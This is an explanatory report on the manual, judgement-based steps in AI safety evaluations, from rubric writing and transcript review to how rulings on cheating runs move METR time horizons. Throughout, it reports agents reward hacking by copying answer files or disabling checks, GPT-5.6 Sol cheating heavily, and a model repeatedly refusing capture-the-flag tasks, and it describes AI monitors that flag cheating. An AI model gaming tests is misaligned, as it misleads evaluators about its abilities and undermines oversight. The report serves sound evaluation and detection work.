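# Documentation and independent checking of manual, judgement-based steps in AI safety evaluations

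## Which steps of an AI safety evaluation are done by hand?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it from doing harm. AI developers run these tests on their own models, as do government institutes and independent organisations. A developer usually publishes its results in a model report (also called a system card), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and risks. Most readers see the result of an evaluation there as a number, such as the percentage of tasks an agent completed or the percentage of harmful requests a model refused.

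People make many of the decisions behind an evaluation score, even when software does the scoring. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that cooperate on AI testing, defines an automated evaluation as one in which nobody directly judges whether each answer is correct. People still have to choose the questions, write the marking criteria, read some of the output and decide what to do when a test breaks. The test is also narrower than the conclusion people draw from it. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as the broader judgement on whether the evidence supports a claim about risk.

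### One evaluation from start to finish

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a new AI agent could carry out long computing jobs without help, since such an agent might also be able to carry out a cyberattack. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The team gives the agent 100 computing tasks. The shortest take a skilled person a minute or two, and the longest take about four hours.

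Evaluators first choose the tasks and decide what each one is meant to measure. Repairing a broken server, for example, may or may not be good evidence of the ability to break into a working one. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they pick a test, to write down how each candidate test relates to it, and to look through the test items by hand where they can. Experts often compile the items themselves. For DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Tasks also need careful wording. If a task says "write a script" without saying where to save it, and the test looks in only one folder, a capable agent can fail. To catch such tasks, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends checking that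 two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same pass or fail verdict.

Next the team writes down what a correct answer looks like. For 70 of the tasks, a program can check the result, for instance by testing whether the server responds, but someone should first produce a working solution to each task and confirm that the program accepts it. Anthropic recommends this reference solution because it proves that the task is solvable and that the checks work. The other 30 tasks require a written answer, such as an explanation of a security flaw, and these need a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for scoring answers. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did this. Its staff wrote guidance on what made each answer correct, partially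 correct or incorrect, then revised the question and guidance together over two or three rounds of trial answers. If the guidance requires two out of five possible points, the question has to ask for two. In the example, somebody must decide how to score an explanation that names the flaw but gets its cause wrong, for example whether it earns half the marks or none.

Before the agent can act on a server, someone must build a harness, the software that gives the AI model its tools, memory and instructions during the test. Anthropic calls this the agent harness and uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs the tasks and adds up the grades. A person decides which tools to include, how long the agent may work and whether it may retry a failed command. OpenAI points out that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries, but never finish it in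 a simpler one. A team estimating the most that an agent can do should build the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably have, while a team comparing two agents should use the same setup for both.

The team also has to tune that setup on tasks outside the final test, or it will fit the harness to the test it reports. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, so a team that wants 100 final tasks would need roughly 330 to 500 in all. NAAIMES also asks for a record of each change to the setup, why it was made, and what happened to the results, so that outsiders can judge whether the final test was fair.

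Then the team runs the agent. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, replies, tool calls and any visible reasoning. Each attempt should also start from a clean environment, because leftover files from one run can contain the answer to the next. Even at this stage, a person decides how many attempts to allow per task and which set of runs counts as the final result. NAAIMES tells evaluators to begin with small trial runs to find bugs, and to label every log as a debugging, development or final run. Without the label, a team could later treat a disappointing final run as a development run.

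Suppose the agent attempts each task once. The checking program marks the 70 practical tasks. An AI grader, a language model that applies the rubric, marks the 30 written answers, and a human grader marks a sample of them again using the same rubric. The first tally is 60 passes, 8 partly correct answers, 27 failures and 5 runs in which the agent never made a real attempt. Three of those five runs crashed, and in the other two the agent refused the task as dangerous.

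The team must now decide whether a partly correct answer passes. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several components, since an agent that completes most of the task is better than one that fails immediately. That makes sense for a developer who wants to improve a product, but a team that wants to know whether an agent can finish a job alone has some reason to fail all eight.

The evaluator must also decide how to score the five abortive runs. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, covered such cases in its guidelines on drawing out a model's full abilities. It divided failures into spurious ones, which come from bugs or from habits that a little training would remove; real ones, which have no obvious fix; and tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might cause trouble on others. Crashes and ethical refusals both count as spurious, and METR gave evaluators three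 ways to handle them: fix the problem and run the task again, patch the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting a crash as a success can be reasonable in a safety test because underrating the agent is usually more dangerous than overrating it. METR also warned researchers not to use their discretion over exclusions to lower the total score, and wrote that a large drop after they remove or redo runs is evidence of gaming. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that an evaluator who excuses a real failure as spurious gets an estimate that is too high, and one who misses a spurious failure gets an estimate that is too low.

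Someone has to read transcripts to sort failures. Many transcripts in the experiments for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* ran to 10,000 words. At that length, 100 runs come to a million words, so the team will probably read a selection and search the rest with a script. In its protocol, METR (2024) tells evaluators to have someone read every run that scored below full marks and work out why.

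Finding undeserved successes requires reading the passing runs as well as the failures. Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting a high score by a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend, such as finding a solution file in the test environment or disabling a check that the agent's code would fail. In the example, a reader finds that the agent opened a file containing the expected output in 4 of the 60 passing runs. In three of them, it copied the contents. In the fourth, it displayed every file in the folder, including the answer, and then worked through the task in its own way. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the fourth run was cheating.

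To calculate the score, the team now has to decide how to count the partly correct answers, the suspected cheats and the abortive runs. The score is 56 out of 100 if they all count as failures and 73 if they all count as successes. Such choices have also changed published results.

The way the team summarises the runs can widen the gap between the strict and generous counts. METR's 2024 protocol converts success rates into a length of time. Evaluators sort the tasks into levels, where level *n* holds tasks that take a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. They average the success rate within each level, add the averages to get a total *L*, and compute a horizon *H* = 4^*L* ÷ 60, in hours. If the 100 tasks fall evenly into four levels, *L* is the number of passes divided by 25. The strict count of 56 passes then gives *L* = 2.24 and a horizon of about 22 minutes. The generous count of 73 gives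 *L* = 2.92 and a horizon of about 57 minutes, more than two and a half times as long.

If the team had run each task several times, it would also have had to decide whether to require one success or success on every attempt. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of four has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. Its chance of succeeding in all three, which Anthropic works out as an example, is about 42% (0.75³).

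The last stage is the conclusion about risk. METR wrote that an evaluator has to settle what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and how far to adjust the measured score for better tools or further training later. It added in 2024 that it had no overall mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend. Suppose the team sets its own threshold at one hour and doubles the measured horizon to allow for later improvement. The 22-minute horizon becomes about 45 minutes and stays below the threshold, while the 57-minute horizon becomes nearly two hours and exceeds it. The ruling on the partly correct answers can therefore change the conclusion about risk, although the grader who made it may never have heard of the threshold.

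### Four kinds of manual step

A manual step is any part of an evaluation that a person does by hand, including writing a script for one use. The example has four kinds of manual step: one-off scripts, labels and reference answers, grades and exclusions, and judgements about risk. All four mix mechanical work, which has a right result, with judgement, where two competent people could reasonably decide differently.

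| Kind of manual step | Mechanical work in the example | Work that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One-off scripts | Merging the 100 result files into one table | Choosing which phrases in a transcript signal a refusal |
| Labels and reference answers | Copying the output of a working solution into the answer file | Deciding which other answers are also correct |
| Grades and exclusions | Entering a score in the right row | Deciding whether a run was cheating |
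| Judgements about risk | Comparing the horizon with the one-hour line | Choosing the line and the allowance for later improvement |

One-off scripts can look automated but still depend on a person's judgement. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a few lines of code drop incomplete runs, and a few more flag any message from the AI system that contains "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry" as a possible refusal. A person picked those words, and the script will miss any refusal that uses none of them, in every transcript where one occurs.

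### Mechanical slips and differences of judgement

Suppose an analyst enters the score for task 41 in the row for task 42. The log contains the correct score, so anyone who compares it with the table will find the error, and a program could compare all 100 rows in a second.

The log does not show whether the fourth suspicious run was cheating. If two readers disagree, one of them may have misread the transcript, or the rubric may be too vague to decide the case. A single reader's standard can also drift over a long day or lean towards the result the team expects, and that reader will probably lean the same way on a second reading. These problems need different checks. For objective labels, such as whether a tool call succeeded, Dubois and colleagues consider a direct measurement or one careful human grader enough, with extra graders only to catch lapses of attention. For subjective labels,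 such as harmfulness, they want several graders, ideally people who do not know what result the researchers hope for, and a statistical measure of how far they agree.

Some steps that look mechanical require judgement, such as dropping incomplete runs. For example, a run may stop because the agent has used up its token budget, the amount of text it may process. Under METR's guidelines, a wrongly set budget is a bug, and the evaluator should correct for it. If the agent used up a fair budget by checking every step, that is a tradeoff, and the evaluator may let the failure stand after trying to fix the habit on practice tasks. The log may look much the same in both cases. A team whose script drops every such run is deciding, without noticing, that none of these failures should count.

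### Documenting, repeating and checking a step

Documenting the decision on the four suspected cheats means recording which runs the team marked as failed, under what rule, who decided and why, and keeping the transcripts. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

To repeat the step, a second analyst applies the same rule to the saved transcripts and compares the two lists. Rerunning the agent on all 100 tasks is a different kind of repetition, and its results are harder to interpret. A model's output varies from run to run even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a different score does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake the first time.

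An independent check is a review by someone who did not do the work and does not answer to those who did. The reviewer can ask whether a rule used in the evaluation was right, which documenting or repeating the work cannot settle. A team can fully document a bad decision, and a keyword script that misses some refusals will miss the same ones when it is run again. But without a record, the reviewer can do little more than ask people what they remember, and keeping such records is a new practice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

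METR designed its 2024 protocol to depend as little as possible on the subjective judgements of a small group, and to let an outside evaluator audit the result. For part of this audit, the companion guidelines say that a reviewer would read the transcripts of the test runs, confirm that every failed run has a summary of what happened and why, and check that the failure is of a type the evaluators were allowed to leave uncorrected. The reviewer would need the transcripts as well as the summaries, because a summary such as "opened the answer file" would not show whether the agent copied the answer or ignored it.

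## How much of the work is manual?

Nobody appears to have published a survey, interview study or set of time records showing how evaluation staff divide their hours between scripts, labels, grading and judgement, so any percentage for the manual share would be a guess.

Researchers have interviewed people who do this work, but they asked about other things. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues spoke for about an hour each with five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks with a way to score them. They mostly asked how the developers built their tests and kept them current. The 12 interviews for *Evaluation Cards* (2026), some with staff who run evaluations at government agencies, were about how people interpret results. Interviewers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) asked what motivates people to run evaluations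 and what stops them. The interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) covered the methods and difficulties of people who test products built on language models.

The interviews suggest that the manual work can be heavy. The developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that his expert annotators went through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling, which he found extremely hard to schedule. Participants from industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) rather than published benchmarks. Companies rarely share these internal methods, so it is even harder to tell how many hours they take.

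A few papers give times for a single task. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared rival plans and code for evaluating AI agents. They needed 68 minutes per case on average, or about 45 hours for one pass through the 40 cases. Graders for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests agents on remote-work projects, had up to 20 minutes to decide whether an agent's work was acceptable, and most finished sooner because the work often had glaring errors. Grading will probably take longer as agents improve, because subtle errors are harder to find. Neither test is a safety evaluation, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

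### Reading thousands of transcripts

Better evidence comes from evaluators who had more transcripts than they could read. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two developers each attempted 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks ten times. In these tasks, an agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text (the flag). AISI usually reports the share of tasks a model solves. It wanted to know whether bugs, refusals or a poor setup had distorted that share, and what the models did during the runs.

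People first read a selection of failed runs from ten of the tasks, which means at most 900 transcripts (ten tasks, nine models, ten attempts each) and probably far fewer. They noticed that some models refused and that others gave up partway through or got stuck in loops. Programs then counted the messages in all 6,390 transcripts, sorted them by type and tallied which tools each model had used. For more detailed questions, AISI searched for key phrases and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, check individual messages for statements such as a claim that the task was unsolvable.

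The GPT-4.1 checks covered only ten failed runs from each of the nine models and cost about £300 in total. At that rate, checking the full set of runs would have cost around £21,000, or somewhat less because successful runs tended to be shorter.

The worst fault was in the results for a model the study calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, and it called that tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried. Another model, B5, set off a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they were expected to call one nearly every time,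 and two barely used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to high. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the study, mentions one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts but leaves out B4's 30%.

In this case people found the problem and programs measured its size. AISI acknowledged that its manual review needed a tighter protocol. Its reviewers had no standard way to record which features they saw or how often, and they did not choose a sample that would let them estimate how common a feature was in the full set.

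The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had a similar backlog when it searched its evaluations for cheating. It had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Reading a sample works badly when the behaviour is rare. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no cheating.

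CAISI therefore gave each transcript to three AI reviewers. The reviewers received a rubric with the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what did and did not count, and an "other" category for anything new. They also received the original score and the intended solution. For each suspected case, a reviewer returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the confidence scores and reported the cases with an average of 5 or more.

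People still did a good deal of the work in the AI-assisted review described in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Staff checked flagged cases by hand and used the mistakes they found to improve the rubric. They deliberately had the AI reviewers flag too many cases at first, for example every internet search, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never look at a case that wasn't flagged. When the AI reviewers disagreed, staff looked for the unclear rule behind the disagreement and rewrote it. They also saved their own labels to test later versions of the system. When cheating is rare, CAISI suggests using the tools to find the affected runs and then discarding them manually.

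Some of these decisions were about what the test should allow. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit known software flaws, and CAISI's instructions had banned them from looking up "any additional information" about the flaw. Staff thought it fair for an agent to download the program's source code, since human security researchers often do so, and changed the rule to permit it. An AI reviewer could have applied either version of the rule, but someone had to decide which one made the better test.

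### Where people still grade

A program can check whether an agent has submitted the right flag. Grading a long explanation automatically is much harder, because a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference answer and a wrong one can closely match it. In specialist subjects, a layperson may also miss a plausible mistake. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated AI replies to mental-health prompts by hand. The benchmark developer in the Li study said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Chemistry and biology tests need experts for similar reasons, and DualChem, for example, used PhD-level reviewers.

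The most direct comparison of cost comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on four sets of answers that experts had already marked. For two of the sets, they also recruited three non-experts as graders. Administrative assistants marked student essays, and research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked answers about laboratory techniques. The table compares these non-experts with the model GPT-4.1, which graded each answer in one step using the experts' rubric. Error is the average distance from the experts' grade, as a share of the marking scale.

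| Answers graded | One non-expert person | GPT-4.1 | Average error, people | Average error, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 student essays | 5 hours, $300 | 10 seconds, $0.19 | 16% | 13% |
| 48 biology answers | 4 hours, $240 | 16 seconds, $0.16 | 19% | 12% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the AI grader's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays. On biology it shrank to 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The cost of human grading assumes RAND's rate of $60 an hour. At a crowd-work rate of about $16 an hour, the AI grader would still have been roughly 400 times cheaper.

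There is little reason, then, to pay non-experts for large batches of routine marking. The study gives much less reason to stop using experts. Dev and colleagues needed expert grades to measure anyone's error, and their cost estimate assumes that those grades already exist. Three biologists with doctorates marked the biology answers against lists of 1 to 22 criteria per question. The study also used answers from Mistral-7B, a small language model, and a grader that handles those well might do worse on the longer, more convincing answers that a stronger model writes.

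Even teams that expect large savings from AI judges tend to keep some human grading. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) roughly estimates that three people would need a combined 35 hours a week to score 100 five-minute conversations with a voice assistant, while AI judges would cost a few dollars. But the estimate still includes full human review for the two most contentious of the eight qualities scored, and a 10% spot check of the rest.

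### What shared tools have replaced

Shared software now does much of the routine work that teams would otherwise have to script themselves. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs evaluations and saves every transcript in a common format, and a companion library, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made versions of public benchmarks. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with AISI, runs scanners on those transcripts. A scanner automatically checks for one feature, using either simple rules or an AI model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use missing tools. Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US centre CAISI, describes how CAISI advised Scout's developers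 on features it needed for its own work.

A new question usually still needs a new scanner. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) used Scout to check whether a model's final answer followed from its reasoning, but the researchers had to write their own categories of inconsistency, a procedure for choosing between them and limits on what the scanner could judge. Records from other software also need to be converted. *Transect* (2026), a package built on Scout, includes an importer for logs from the agent software OpenClaw.

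Data preparation also still requires some custom work. Dubois and colleagues started with logs already in Inspect's format, but still had to check that each model had the same number of attempts and standardise the scores to get a usable set of 1,247 transcripts. CAISI had to collect intended solutions from each benchmark separately because developers do not supply them in a consistent format. Without such context, a scanner can misclassify what it finds. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scanners flagged missing Python packages as a fault in CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The benchmark omits the packages deliberately because installing them is part of the task.

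### Judgement in rubrics and samples

Automation means people read fewer transcripts, but they still have to define what the software should look for. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault, such as leaked answers and broken tools. To develop and test them, five people graded 770 transcripts and then another 742. They graded from 0 to 3, where 2 meant a clear fault that did not seem to affect the test's validity and 3 meant a fault that undermined it. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. Two AI models and the human grader were all unsure whether this was a fault or a fair use of public knowledge, and each gave it a 1.

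The wording of a rubric can matter more than the choice of AI model. RAND's researchers tried several ways of instructing GPT-4.1 to grade HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Its average error was about 10% with the original rubric and about 44% with a version that an AI model had rewritten to add structure and detail. A team would need expert-graded answers to discover that the more detailed rubric was worse.

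People also choose which transcripts to read, and this affects what they can conclude. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling by length and by score, and looking closely at runs that barely passed or succeeded suspiciously fast. Such a sample helps find problems but misrepresents how common they are, unless the team corrects for how it picked the runs.

Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a team must read to support different claims. Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a certain fault, and its readers catch 80% of such faults. If the true rate were 5%, they would spot a fault in 4% of transcripts, and the chance of reading 75 without spotting any would be just under 5% (0.96⁷⁵). So 75 transcripts are enough if the readers spot no faults. A scanner that catches only half the faults would need about 120. However, the team chooses the 5% limit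 and assumes that its readers catch 80% of faults.

Measuring how many faults a scanner misses takes far more work. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed faults for a usable estimate. To find that many, people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contained a fault, and about 10,000 if 1% did. To save time, the researchers read extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but they still struggled to reach 100. Teams therefore most need automation for the rarest faults, where checking it takes the most work.

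Automation can still reduce the total amount of work, because a team can write a rubric once and use it on thousands of transcripts. An outsider can also inspect a rubric more easily than the private standards of a dozen readers. But a mistake in the rubric, unlike a mistake by one reader, affects every transcript.

A careful team may put many hours into a test before an AI grader marks anything. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents on office work rather than safety, used an AI grader, but two experts wrote the tasks and checked the rubrics. Two other reviewers then judged whether each of 72 criteria had enough evidence behind it, and an adjudicator settled the six they disagreed on. Separate experts audited the grader. Counting only human-graded answers would leave out nearly all of this work.

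### What a proper count would record

Screening scientific literature is similar to reading transcripts. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a team spent 1,628 person-minutes deciding which records belonged in a review, or 1.44 minutes per record. That total excludes about three hours for the introductory meeting, practice screening and discussion of the practice results. The researchers also timed AI models on the same job, but warned against comparing the human and AI times directly because the AI times covered software processing, not continuous human labour.

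To avoid both gaps, a count for AI evaluations would need staff to log person-minutes for each step, including training, meetings and abandoned attempts, separately from the time that software runs unattended. Staff would also note which work they could reuse, since 40 hours spent on a rubric comes to only two hours per evaluation if twenty evaluations use it.

The log should show how many transcripts people read in full, how many they skimmed and how many they opened only at a flagged message, as well as how they chose them. It should also show how many grades an AI grader assigned, how many of those a person checked and how many that person changed. Manual work is harder to define for scripts now that AI systems can write them. If a coding agent writes a script in a minute and an analyst spends an hour checking it, the hour counts as manual work, but if nobody checks the script, the log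 will show almost no manual work, regardless of the choices the script contains.

Hours would also be a poor measure of how much a decision matters. In the invented evaluation above, copying scores into a table might take an afternoon, while deciding whether partly correct answers pass might take five minutes and change 8 results out of 100. The log should therefore list each judgement call separately, with the number of results that depend on it.

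## How far can one manual decision move a result?

One decision about cheating raised METR's estimate of one AI model's abilities from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, a factor of about 24. METR has since published results for several models under more than one scoring rule, so readers can see how much the results depend on manual decisions.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR still reports a time horizon, but it now calculates it by fitting a curve instead of using the 2024 formula. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks while being timed, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each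 task. The agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, and each attempt passes or fails.

A program looks for the curve that best matches the passes and failures:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

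METR estimates the uncertainty in the horizon by recalculating it many times on random redraws of its tasks and attempts, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. A wide range means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks were in the test. But each run keeps its original score in the redraws, so the range doesn't show how the horizon would change if people had scored the runs by another rule.

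People shape those scores at several points. They tune the harness and usually estimate a task's length when they have no reliable human times for it. After the runs, AI models and keyword searches flag attempts that look like cheating, and staff flag more by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. Staff may also fix or drop a broken task.

### Three models under different scoring rules

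The table compares published estimates for three OpenAI models. Each ratio divides an estimate by the one for the same model under METR's usual rule, which counts a run with cheating as a failure.

| Model | How people treated the runs | 50% time horizon | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating fails | 2 h 42 min | 1 | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| | Cheating fails, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | 1.3 | Not given |
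| | Cheating counts as success | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 | Upper end about 10 h |
| | Cheating counts as success, seven tasks removed | 5 h 15 min | 1.9 | 2 h to 17.4 h |
| GPT-5.4 | Cheating fails | About 6 h | 1 | Not given |
| | Before human review | About 13 h | 2.2 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating fails | 11.3 h | 1 | 5 h to 40 h |
| | Runs with cheating discarded | 71 h | 6.3 | 13 h to 11,400 h |
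| | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 h | Over 23 | Not given |

METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it flagged 27 as possible cheating. People read those 27 and judged that 14 were real cheating. Marking those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the time horizon by more than an hour and reduced the upper end of the confidence interval from about 10 hours to about 6.

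All four estimates for this model lie within the first interval, whose two ends differ by a factor of 4.7. The scoring still matters, because making both changes moves the whole interval and raises its upper end from just under 6 hours to more than 17. A reader needs that upper end to judge how capable the model might be, and not only the most likely figure.

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators. OpenAI gives no interval, so the ratio of 2.2 can't be compared with one directly, but METR's intervals for models of about that strength are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

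METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. The scoring rule affected the model's result more than the sampling of tasks did, since the estimates of 71 and 270 hours both fall outside the interval for the usual rule. The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR wrote that it considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

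### Why strong models are so sensitive

A single manual decision can move the result further for a more capable model, because the test has fewer tasks that are hard for it. Suppose the only evidence were an agent's success rate on 16-hour tasks, and *β* were 0.6, close to the value implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. A success rate of 45% would give a horizon of about 11 hours, 65% would give about 45 hours, and 85% about 290 hours. A real fit uses all the tasks and adjusts *β* as well, but the long tasks still have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%.

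The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. A few decisions about cheating can therefore determine the success rate on the longest tasks, and a time horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of any task the model attempted. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

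None of the three rules for cheating is clearly right. Marking the run as a failure is reasonable because the agent hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. But the resulting 11.3 hours could be too low, because the agent might have solved the task if no shortcut had been available. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. The resulting figure may still be useful to someone worried about what an agent can achieve by any means, although the shortcut may not exist outside the test environment.

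Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining runs resemble the discarded ones, which was not the case for GPT-5.6 Sol. After METR removed the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours (more than a year of round-the-clock work).

A better remedy might be to close the shortcuts, tell the agent more plainly what it may not do, and run the tasks again. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. But reruns take time. METR learned on 12 November 2025 that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing. It collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

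### Searching only the failed runs

The removal of seven tasks from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results has a different weakness. To find out whether the model was failing because the tasks were too hard or because they were broken, METR staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some of the failures looked genuine, but in others the task required tools that the agent lacked, or the instructions were ambiguous. Removing the seven tasks that METR judged faulty raised the horizon by 28%.

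METR calls this "a highly biased procedure", because it investigated only failed runs. A broken task can also help an agent, for instance if the scoring program accepts incomplete work, but reading failed runs won't reveal such a task. Because the procedure removes only the faults that lower a score, the estimate is likely to rise whether or not the original was too low.

The review for cheating has the opposite bias, since changing a pass to a failure can only lower the score. The two biases don't cancel, because METR searched for cheating and broken tasks with different methods and thoroughness. Its cheating monitor covered 385 runs and had caught 95% of known examples from other models. To find broken tasks, METR relied on people reading failures, and it gives no figure for how many faults they would catch. METR kept 2 hours 42 minutes as its main result and presented the higher figure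 only as a check.

Removing the same seven tasks also raised the horizon of GPT-5, the earlier OpenAI model, by about 28%, so METR's comparison between the two models still held. A fault that affects two models equally doesn't distort a comparison between them, but it does distort a comparison of either one with a fixed limit. Cheating usually distorts both kinds of comparison, because some models cheat far more than others.

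In January 2026, METR revised its tasks more thoroughly, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 (METR, 2026). It generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on, or their scoring contained errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes.

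METR attributes most of the change to the new set of tasks and to chance, and less of it to the new software that ran the tasks. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, but the apparent doubling time of horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones, although METR measured fewer models the second time.

### Decisions that involve no grading

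The choice of harness can matter as much as the scoring. METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness. The comparison is rough because the two tests didn't use exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different way of working.

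The choice of token budget can also change a result. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens could have underestimated the model even if it had graded every run correctly.

METR has timings from people for only five of the 31 tasks in its current set that take a person eight hours or more, and it uses estimates of task length for the rest. According to its March post on the assumptions behind its results (METR, 2026), about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three.

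Errors of that size inflate the time horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated. METR's rough correction lowered these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

The same post describes a plain error. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting program contained an extra term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the horizon came out too long. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier ones.

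This was a mistake in the analysis, not the grading. No pass or failure changed, and nobody had to reread a transcript. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so an outsider could rerun this step and look for such a mistake. To tell whether the 14 runs were really cheating, an outsider would also need the transcripts.

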